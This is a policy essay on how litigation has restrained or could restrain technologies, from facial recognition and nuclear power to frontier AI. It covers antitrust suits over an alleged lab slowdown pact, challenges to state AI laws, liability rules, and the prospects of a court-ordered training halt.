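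Courts in Buenos Aires went further than Detroit's settlement. The city had introduced cameras in 2019 to find about 40,000 fugitives. One man spent six days in custody because of a mistake in the fugitive database. Campaigners sued, and in April 2022 a judge suspended the system after finding evidence that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people who were not on the list. That September, another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally because it lacked the oversight the law required. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023 but allowed the city to restart the system once it had proper controls. The case kept the cameras' face matching off for much longer than *Bridges* did in Wales, although officials had already stopped using it in 2020, when people began wearing masks during the pandemic.

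The European Court of Human Rights addressed the use of facial recognition against protesters in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures on social media, apparently with facial recognition, and probably used live cameras to catch him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man protest.

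The European judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. They objected to any use of such intrusive technology to identify a peaceful protester, so better rules would not have solved the problem. But Russia had left the European human rights system by then and does not carry out the court's judgments, so the ruling is more useful to protesters in countries that still obey the court than it was to Glukhin.

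### Face scanning by US immigration agents

American immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government databases holding more than 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Illinois sued in January 2026, partly over the app, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) doesn't help its case because the law does not bind federal agents.

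In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and three people who had watched immigration agents at work sued the Department of Homeland Security. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that agents scan or photograph observers, keep records on them and retaliate, such as by cancelling their membership of programmes for faster airport screening. The plaintiffs rely on the First Amendment and on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the records federal agencies may keep about protest and speech. They also allege that the department dropped a 2023 directive that limited its use of facial recognition. If so, an agency's own rules are a weak safeguard without a court order to enforce them.

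EPIC wants the court to cancel what it calls a secret policy of recording protesters. Even if it won completely, agents could still scan people they suspect of being in the country illegally. A judge in Oregon has issued a preliminary injunction in a case where agents used face matching, but that case challenges warrantless immigration arrests, not the app, Mobile Fortify. By early December, there was no public sign that any court had ordered agents to stop using it.

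### Places with and without a private right to sue

Texas passed a biometric privacy law in 2009, a year after Illinois. It allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue. None did until 2022, 13 years after the law passed and seven years after Illinois residents sued Facebook. Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement. A determined attorney general can therefore get more money than private plaintiffs, but Texans had to wait for one to sue.

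Most states had no comparable law during those years. The Clearview settlement gives a rough idea of the difference, because it divided the money according to the strength of each group's claims. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, people in three states with other useful laws five, and everyone else one. Hamilton notes that Clearview has also extended its opt-out system beyond Illinois, or stopped doing business in a state, when a new privacy law required it.

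Companies now design products around these differences. When Amazon's Ring doorbells began to recognise familiar visitors in December 2025, the feature was unavailable in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. Portland bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, and lets people sue. Residents there who would have liked the feature can't use it, and visitors in most other states have no such legal protection.

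The private right to sue has also encouraged many cases that have little to do with surveillance. White Castle's workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs, and the railway worker scanned his to enter company premises. Lawyers choosing BIPA cases will look for many scans and a defendant that can pay, and the most worrying use of the technology may involve neither.

### City bans and voluntary pauses

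San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. These bans apply to government searches that BIPA does not cover, and they take effect without a lawsuit. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued after the Clearview settlement that privacy laws should also ban government use.

City councils can reverse their restrictions on facial recognition. New Orleans restricted the technology in 2020 and loosened its rules in 2022, when crime was rising. Police can also get around a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Clearview, by contrast, would need a judge's permission or a change in the law to escape its ban on private sales.

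The large technology companies acted faster than courts or most cities. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police departments until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely. No court had ordered any of this, and the protests explain the timing much better than the lawsuits. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview, whose business depends on those customers.

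BIPA suits therefore restricted commercial use more than the bans or the pauses did, and their effects have lasted longer. They did little to limit police use. A ban that also stopped officers from borrowing another force's software would limit it more than any of these settlements has. The European Union's AI Act targets Clearview's method directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, whether the customer is a shop or a police force.

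## Lawsuits that work against caution

The facial recognition suits all pushed companies and police towards more restraint. But courts are just as open to people who think a developer is too cautious or a state's rules go too far. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Eight weeks later, four nonprofits sued the same businesses and Meta to make them stop.

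### The suit over slowing down

The September case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, arose from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the speed of AI progress. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

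The plaintiffs also allege that the companies were already talking in private. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

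Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users in Florida and California, who argue that they will pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain about a price increase instead. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an agreement makes the service worth 10% less for a year. Each subscriber would lose $24, for a total of $240 million. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $720 million. The AI users also want an injunction against the alleged agreement.

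Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

### Why competition law makes a joint pause risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts won't consider any justification for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be illegal per se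 because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument from AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers, but few companies would want to spend years in litigation to test this.

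Felstead applies the law to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk, and having each company sign separately with the same auditor falls in between. Commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

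### The companies' defences

The companies can argue that praising an essay is not an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough by itself. None of the public statements set a speed limit, an end date or a penalty. OpenAI paused training that September after a security incident, so the pause looks more like a company acting alone.

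The plaintiffs have a good answer in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that competitors can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a plan, even if they never agreed on it beforehand. Lehane's confirmation also suggests that three of the companies did more than praise one another. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker because Lehane did not mention that company.

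The companies have a stronger legal position where they asked the government to act. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), courts have generally exempted joint lobbying from antitrust liability, even when it seeks rules that would reduce competition. This exemption probably covers a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several developers called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

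The plaintiffs' biggest problem may be proving a loss. They sued six days after the essay, and Levine reports that they concede the effect on products had not yet appeared. They would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and a jury would need some way to price the difference.

A case against Microsoft gives a rough idea of how such suits fare. ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had weakened OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the users to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI may have a better chance of forcing its subscribers into arbitration, because its terms of use require arbitration.

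The defendants' responses to the *Buist* complaint were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for December 23. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling.

### What would make a joint slowdown legal

Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a specified level of danger would remove most of the risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A court order would do much the same, because if the nonprofits won their injunction, five rivals would have to stop at the same time without any agreement among them.

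Settling the nonprofits' suit would be riskier for the companies. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a deal can break antitrust law even if it settles a lawsuit, so five developers who jointly promised to slow down could face another case like *Buist*. Each could settle separately, but then none would know whether its rivals would slow down too. Litigation is therefore weakest as a bargaining tool when safety plaintiffs want several companies to stop together.

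Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

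Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration opposed the companies' request for an exemption and called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". This suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would spare the companies some of the cost of competing with each other whether or not it made AI safer.

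A smaller antitrust exemption might meet less resistance. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would protect companies working together on AI security risks. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw deprives customers of much less than agreeing to delay model releases.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the government. One worried about industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

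Guidance of this kind would reassure companies about the federal government but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it could not have prevented the *Buist* suit. An existing federal law gives joint research and standard-setting somewhat more protection, by guaranteeing the rule of reason and removing triple damages if the participants notify the government, but it was not written for agreements to stop making products. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing test results but much less true of a pause.

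Fear of antitrust law may already have discouraged some cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. Felstead describes a real legal risk, while Altman publicly refused to wait for permission. A supporter of litigation can point out that the nonprofits did not create this problem, because the Sherman Act dates from 1890 and the *Buist* plaintiffs could have sued even if no safety group had ever gone to court.

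### Suits against state AI laws

Companies also sue to block rules that would bind them. Musk's AI business, then called xAI, sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused a preliminary injunction. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its own data too vaguely to show that the law would reveal one.

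xAI did better in Colorado, without persuading a judge that it was right. A 2024 state law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change what Grok tells people. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in 2027.

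The lawsuit probably made Colorado's lawmakers hurry, but they had been trying to rewrite the law for two years. They had postponed it once, and a working group had proposed a replacement in March, before xAI sued. The original law's safety value is also debatable, since it dealt with discrimination rather than dangerous capabilities.

The Justice Department joined xAI's side in Colorado, the first time it had entered a case challenging a state AI law. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered it to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws. Government lawyers argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional right to equal protection because it allowed companies to treat groups differently to increase diversity. A state that might fight one company for years may be less willing to fight the federal government as well.

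xAI has not succeeded against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which a judge left in force in September 2026.

Laws that affect speech more directly have fared worse. In August 2025 a federal judge sided with X and other challengers and struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. An earlier case that X won could matter more for AI safety. Another California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction against those requirements because they compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

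A developer could use that decision to challenge a law that makes it publish its view of catastrophic risk. The state could reply that safety test results are facts about a product, which governments often require companies to disclose. That reply is easier to defend for a count of security incidents than for an estimate of the chance that a model will escape control.

These cases support law professor Nicholas Bagley's warning that companies can use easy access to the courts to delay regulation. So far, though, judges have left the California disclosure law and the Minnesota ban in place, and Colorado's legislators chose to rewrite their law.

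### Whether lawsuits make developers less candid

An executive who warns of catastrophe now risks being quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, and one who proposes slowing down risks appearing in *Buist*. A cautious lawyer might advise against doing either. No study appears to have measured whether lawsuits have changed what AI developers write in their safety reports, so the claim that lawsuits reduce candour is still conjecture.

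Research on financial reporting gives this idea some support. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies gave out less information after their shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection in 1995 from suits over forecasts.

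But a company can also face a lawsuit for keeping quiet. Douglas Skinner argued in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) that managers announce bad results early partly because shareholders might otherwise sue them for hiding the problem. The long list of risks in Anthropic's share offering fits this pattern.

Injury suits may discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a company may owe more if it knew about one. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to hold back or change findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to keep messages about this advice secret. Meta disputed her account and said nobody had deleted any research. The case is about social media, but it is the closest evidence that fear of lawsuits can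 weaken safety research inside a technology company.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests the opposite. It disclosed security incidents while Florida was suing it, and let outside reviewers publish weaknesses in its internal systems. Other pressures may explain that openness, and nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

### Deleted chats and secret files

Litigation can also harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep users' ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted. The publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might erase the evidence.

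OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that promise for most users, including those who had told ChatGPT about an illness or a failing marriage, although it exempted some business and university accounts. Wang rejected one user's request to join the case to defend his privacy. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved for the case. It later had to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

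Lon Fuller worried about people affected by a ruling who have no voice in court, and ChatGPT's users were in that position. Families and attorneys general who sue over chatbots will want conversation logs too, because the logs can show how often a safeguard fails. Judges could protect users better by ordering a sample of the logs at the start instead of making a company keep them all.

The same power to demand evidence has exposed safety problems that companies had not disclosed. New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over child safety, obtained internal messages about its AI companions. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta's safety staff had objected to chatbots designed for romantic conversations with minors. One employee wrote that managers had refused to let parents turn the chatbots off, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of quoting selectively.

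In another case, American school districts revealed that Meta had stopped a study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Companies would probably not have disclosed either episode in their own safety reports.

Advocates of litigation respond to the worry about candour by arguing that public safety should not depend on a company's willingness to talk. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It also forbids false or misleading statements about such risk and protects whistleblowers. These rules answer much of the objection, because a company can't legally respond to a lawsuit by going silent. But a reporting duty works less well for dangers a company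 has decided not to investigate.

Aviation rules can protect candour while still allowing lawsuits. US law bars plaintiffs in damages cases from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can still seek the underlying facts. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a separate system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar law for AI could keep an incident report out of a damages case while letting the victim's lawyers demand the test results and emails behind it.

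## How far future lawsuits could slow AI

AI has something in common with nuclear power, engineered crops and facial recognition. Opponents of the first two won delays that lasted years, while most facial recognition suits ended only one use of the technology.

| | Nuclear power | Engineered crops | Facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit needed before deployment | Yes, to build and to operate | Usually | Rarely | Not for models; several for a data centre |
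| Fixed site | Yes | Fields, but pollen and seed travel | Some cameras; the software has none | Data centres only |
| Defendants | One agency or utility per plant | One agency and a few seed companies | Many companies and police forces | About five leading US developers, plus foreign rivals |
| Time between releases | Often a decade to build a plant | Several years | Months | About five months per developer |
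| How easily work moves elsewhere | Hardly at all | Farmers can smuggle seed | Customers can change supplier | Developers can rent computers elsewhere; users can copy open models |
| Who can sue | Neighbours, states, environmental groups | Growers at risk of contamination, environmental groups | Anyone scanned, in Illinois; often only officials elsewhere | Injured users, attorneys general, some groups in California |
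| Who loses from delay | Utilities, their customers, people who breathe coal smoke | Seed companies, farmers, sometimes consumers | Vendors, police, some crime victims | Developers, investors, users |

People suing over the training of an AI model have no permit to challenge, and earlier plaintiffs got most of their power from challenging permits. A judge could cancel the permit for a reactor or crop without proof that it would do damage. One such ruling kept engineered alfalfa off most farms for almost four years.

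When a technology was tied to a fixed site, such as a reactor, the families living beside it had an obvious stake. Data centres have neighbours too, but they are harmed by noise and exhaust rather than by anything the model does, so a judge will tend to order quieter fans or cleaner turbines.

The Illinois face-scanning lawsuits did not depend on challenging a permit or a site, because the law set damages for each person scanned. Copyright law also sets damages for each work copied, which helps explain the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. No American law sets damages for each person a dangerous model puts at risk.

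AI developers can lose more from delay, per dollar spent on chips, than utilities lost per dollar spent on reactors in the 1970s. A month's delay then cost an estimated one-third to two-thirds of 1% of a reactor's construction cost. If AI chips have a useful life of five years, they lose about 1.7% of their value each month they sit idle, two and a half to five times the rate for reactors. But the owner can avoid much of that loss by installing the chips elsewhere, which was impossible with a half-built reactor.

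### Earlier studies of restraint

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed or gave up promising technologies. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered. He thinks we underestimate how often restraint happens, because the weapons that governments abandoned are less well known than the ones they built.

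In one of his examples, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Legal doubt can evidently hold back a technology without any court order. The many copyright suits against AI developers have not had that effect so far.

Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features absent or weaker in AI. Developers now sell each model while they build the next, so AI probably differs from those technologies even more than it did when he wrote.

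He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He also doesn't credit a lawsuit with ending any of the projects on his list, so his cases are better evidence that restraint is possible than that courts can cause it.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, studied Europe's rejection of engineered crops in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023). Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people more suspicious of the crops, though neither had any logical connection to them. Supermarkets then dropped engineered ingredients. Campaigners had allies in several governments, and each government could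 ban the crops itself without waiting for the rest of Europe.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), a companion piece by Harrison, estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are Harrison's personal judgements, and he spent only a few hours on most of his cases. They also cover protest in general, so the effect of lawsuits alone must be smaller.

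Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, argues that technologies as broadly useful as AI always spread in the end. Harrison replies that "the end" could be a year, a decade or 300 years away, and that even a short pause might matter for safety. This is a good answer to the claim that delay is impossible, and the delay from a court order would be at the short end of his range.

He thought in 2023 that the main obstacle to a pause was the lack of politicians who supported one. He also expected companies to leave any state that restricted training, just as Oracle and Tesla had moved their headquarters from California to Texas. Moving might protect a developer from a new state law, but not from an injunction already in force, because the order binds the company wherever it is based.

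A reader objected that most plant scientists consider Europe's restrictions on engineered crops a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops. His estimates measure whether campaigners got what they wanted. Anyone who copies the campaigners' methods still has to show that delaying AI would do more good than delaying the crops did.

### Months in court and months between models

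Courts can act quickly when the request is narrow. The Dutch group Offlimits got its order against Grok five weeks after it applied. Elon Musk filed his motion to block OpenAI's conversion in late November 2024, and the judge denied it just over three months later. As of early December 2026, Florida's motion against OpenAI had been pending for more than two months.

A full case takes far longer. Musk's federal suit lasted 21 months from filing to dismissal, even though the judge had moved the trial to an earlier date.

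Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker, and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A developer that releases one major model every five months will release 0.6 models on average while a judge takes three months to consider a motion, and about four during a 21-month case. Five developers on the same schedule would together release three models during the motion and 21 during the case. A preliminary injunction could therefore arrive in time to affect the next model, but a judgment after trial would come too late, after the developer had released several more.

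A court order that bans a named version of a model is soon out of date. A court can reduce this problem by instead banning training above a certain amount of computation, which also covers later models.

An appeal may matter more than the first ruling. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to take some new step, but an order to refrain from something stays in force unless a court suspends it, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County* (2021). An appeal would therefore probably suspend an order to install independent safeguards. Plaintiffs would argue that a ban on new training runs is an order to refrain, though developers could argue that stopping work already under way is a new step. If an appeal suspended an order for a year, each developer could release two or three more models in that time.

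The federal government has moved much faster, without needing a judge to find first that harm was likely. Three days after Fable 5 came out, officials used national security powers to bar foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a related model for vetted partners, according to Faegre Drinker. Anthropic disputed the grounds but disabled both models for every customer because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

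### Liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, while American judges in the ChatGPT cases are still debating whether it is one. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data.

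Two changes make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the judge to make the company disclose relevant documents, and the judge must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. These powers are still much narrower than American discovery.

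The directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defects. But it is still a compensation law, and it gives nobody a right to stop a model. It also excludes free open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims, including some for discrimination, which product liability does not cover. A judge could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims now depend on national rules. The withdrawal matters a good deal to job applicants unfairly rejected by an algorithm, but it hardly affects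 attempts to halt training, which the proposal did not cover either.

Collective actions under the AI Act are more promising for a plaintiff who wants an injunction. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an approved consumer body can sue over breaches that harm consumers' collective interests. It is uncertain whether a consumer body can enforce this duty. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general models, and a developer would argue that a national judge should not decide whether its safety work was adequate before the Commission does. The consumer body would reply that lawmakers added the whole Act to the list of laws it can enforce. If the court agreed, consumer bodies could sue over a specific safety duty without having suffered a loss, a route to court with no American equivalent.

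### Who can enforce American AI laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model that fails a certain test, releasing the model anyway could break the law. A judge could then apply the developer's own written commitment, which is a much clearer standard than "unreasonable risk".

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. An injunction would matter more, and the attorney general could seek one by treating a violation of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

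Private groups might try the same approach, because the UCL lets them sue over violations of some laws that don't themselves give them a right to sue. They would still have to show that they lost money or property, and a developer could argue that lawmakers meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. Developers can also weaken their frameworks before anyone sues, so strict enforcement might encourage vaguer promises.

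New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no private right to sue. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that ban with rules closer to California's. The ban would have been more useful than any other provision in these laws to somebody seeking a court order against a release.

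The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, the first such requirement in the country, according to Faegre Drinker. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. A damaging audit could give an attorney general the kind of proof that, in the November 2026 suit against five developers, has to be assembled from public statements and incident reports.

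California's 2025 law on companion chatbots already lets an injured person sue for an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation. A company that broke the law once for each of 100,000 injured users would owe at least $100 million. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let injured people and federal and state attorneys general sue over defective AI products. Congress has not passed it. Both measures deal with harm to users, so a private right to sue modelled on them would do little for people who fear a catastrophe.

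### Federal override and licences

States kept passing AI laws after President Trump warned them not to, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years.

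The effect of a federal override on lawsuits would depend on its wording. If Congress blocked only state laws written specifically for AI and left general consumer law in place, Florida's suit against OpenAI might survive. A broader override could also end injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a federally approved drug because the drug law contained no similar override.

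Senators have discussed a stronger federal role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, the developer could challenge that decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. But the talks had stalled by late September. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

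As described, a plan like this would give developers better access to court than safety groups, though Congress could write the bill differently. Developers could challenge a decision to block a model. But if they may release any model the government has not blocked, safety groups might have no decision to challenge, because an official who does nothing issues no approval for a court to cancel. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

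A true licensing scheme would let lawsuits slow AI much more. If a developer needed approval before each large training run, a judge who found the agency's reasons inadequate could cancel the approval and halt the run. Opponents would still need standing, and courts might leave an approval in force while the agency corrected its reasoning, as they now often can in environmental cases. The federal framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 requires no such approval. Faegre Drinker notes that developers may give the government early access to their models but do not have to.

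### If courts restrict features and uses

Future lawsuits are most likely to lead to restrictions on what AI products do, because companies have already accepted some after being sued. Such restrictions require an injured user or an attorney general to sue, a law that covers the harm, and a feature that the company can remove without withdrawing the whole model. Chat for minors and the editing of photographs of real people both meet these conditions.

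If judges began ordering specific safeguards after trials, that would be a sign that lawsuits could slow AI more. So far, companies have mostly chosen their own safeguards. Other signs would be more states copying California's private right to sue over companion chatbots, or companies leaving features out in the states with the strictest laws, as Amazon's Ring did with face recognition.

Most such restrictions would slow the use of AI by particular groups without changing the pace of training. Limits on autonomous agents could be an exception. If courts made developers pay for break-ins by their agents, developers might restrict the agents they use in their own research, which could delay new models as well as products.

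### If courts delay data centres

A lawsuit can delay a data centre only if a permit is missing, a zoning decision was unlawful or the site breaches pollution law, and only if the plaintiff lives nearby or represents people who do. Such cases will probably become more common as companies build more sites. How much they slow AI depends on how many sites they delay at once.

A lawsuit that blocks one data centre can matter a great deal to the people living nearby while barely delaying the developer's next model. Suppose a developer plans to double its computing power in a year by opening ten equal data centres. If a lawsuit keeps one of them closed, the developer finishes the year with 95% of the planned total and, at the same rate of growth, makes up the difference in about four weeks. If lawsuits keep three closed, it finishes with 85% and needs about twelve weeks.

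To slow frontier AI development, plaintiffs would have to win in many places, and on grounds that a new hearing or a better filter could not quickly fix. Developers' financial reports would be a good place to look for evidence of a slowdown, such as statements that lawsuits had delayed data center openings, reduced computing capacity or postponed a training run. A rise in the number of lawsuits would be much weaker evidence, because developers can often work around them.

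### If a court halts frontier training

No plaintiff has yet met all the conditions for a court-ordered halt to AI training. A judge would have to find that training probably breaks an existing law, accept that the danger justifies stopping it, and write an order that developers can follow. The order would have to survive an appeal and bind enough of the leading companies to keep the work from moving to their rivals. A joint settlement could cover several companies, but it would carry antitrust risk.

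Under present law, a court-ordered halt lasting longer than one five-month release cycle seems unlikely. A narrower order seems more plausible, such as one barring agents from the internet during training until outside experts have checked the containment. That order might delay a training run for weeks, or longer if the developer kept failing the check.

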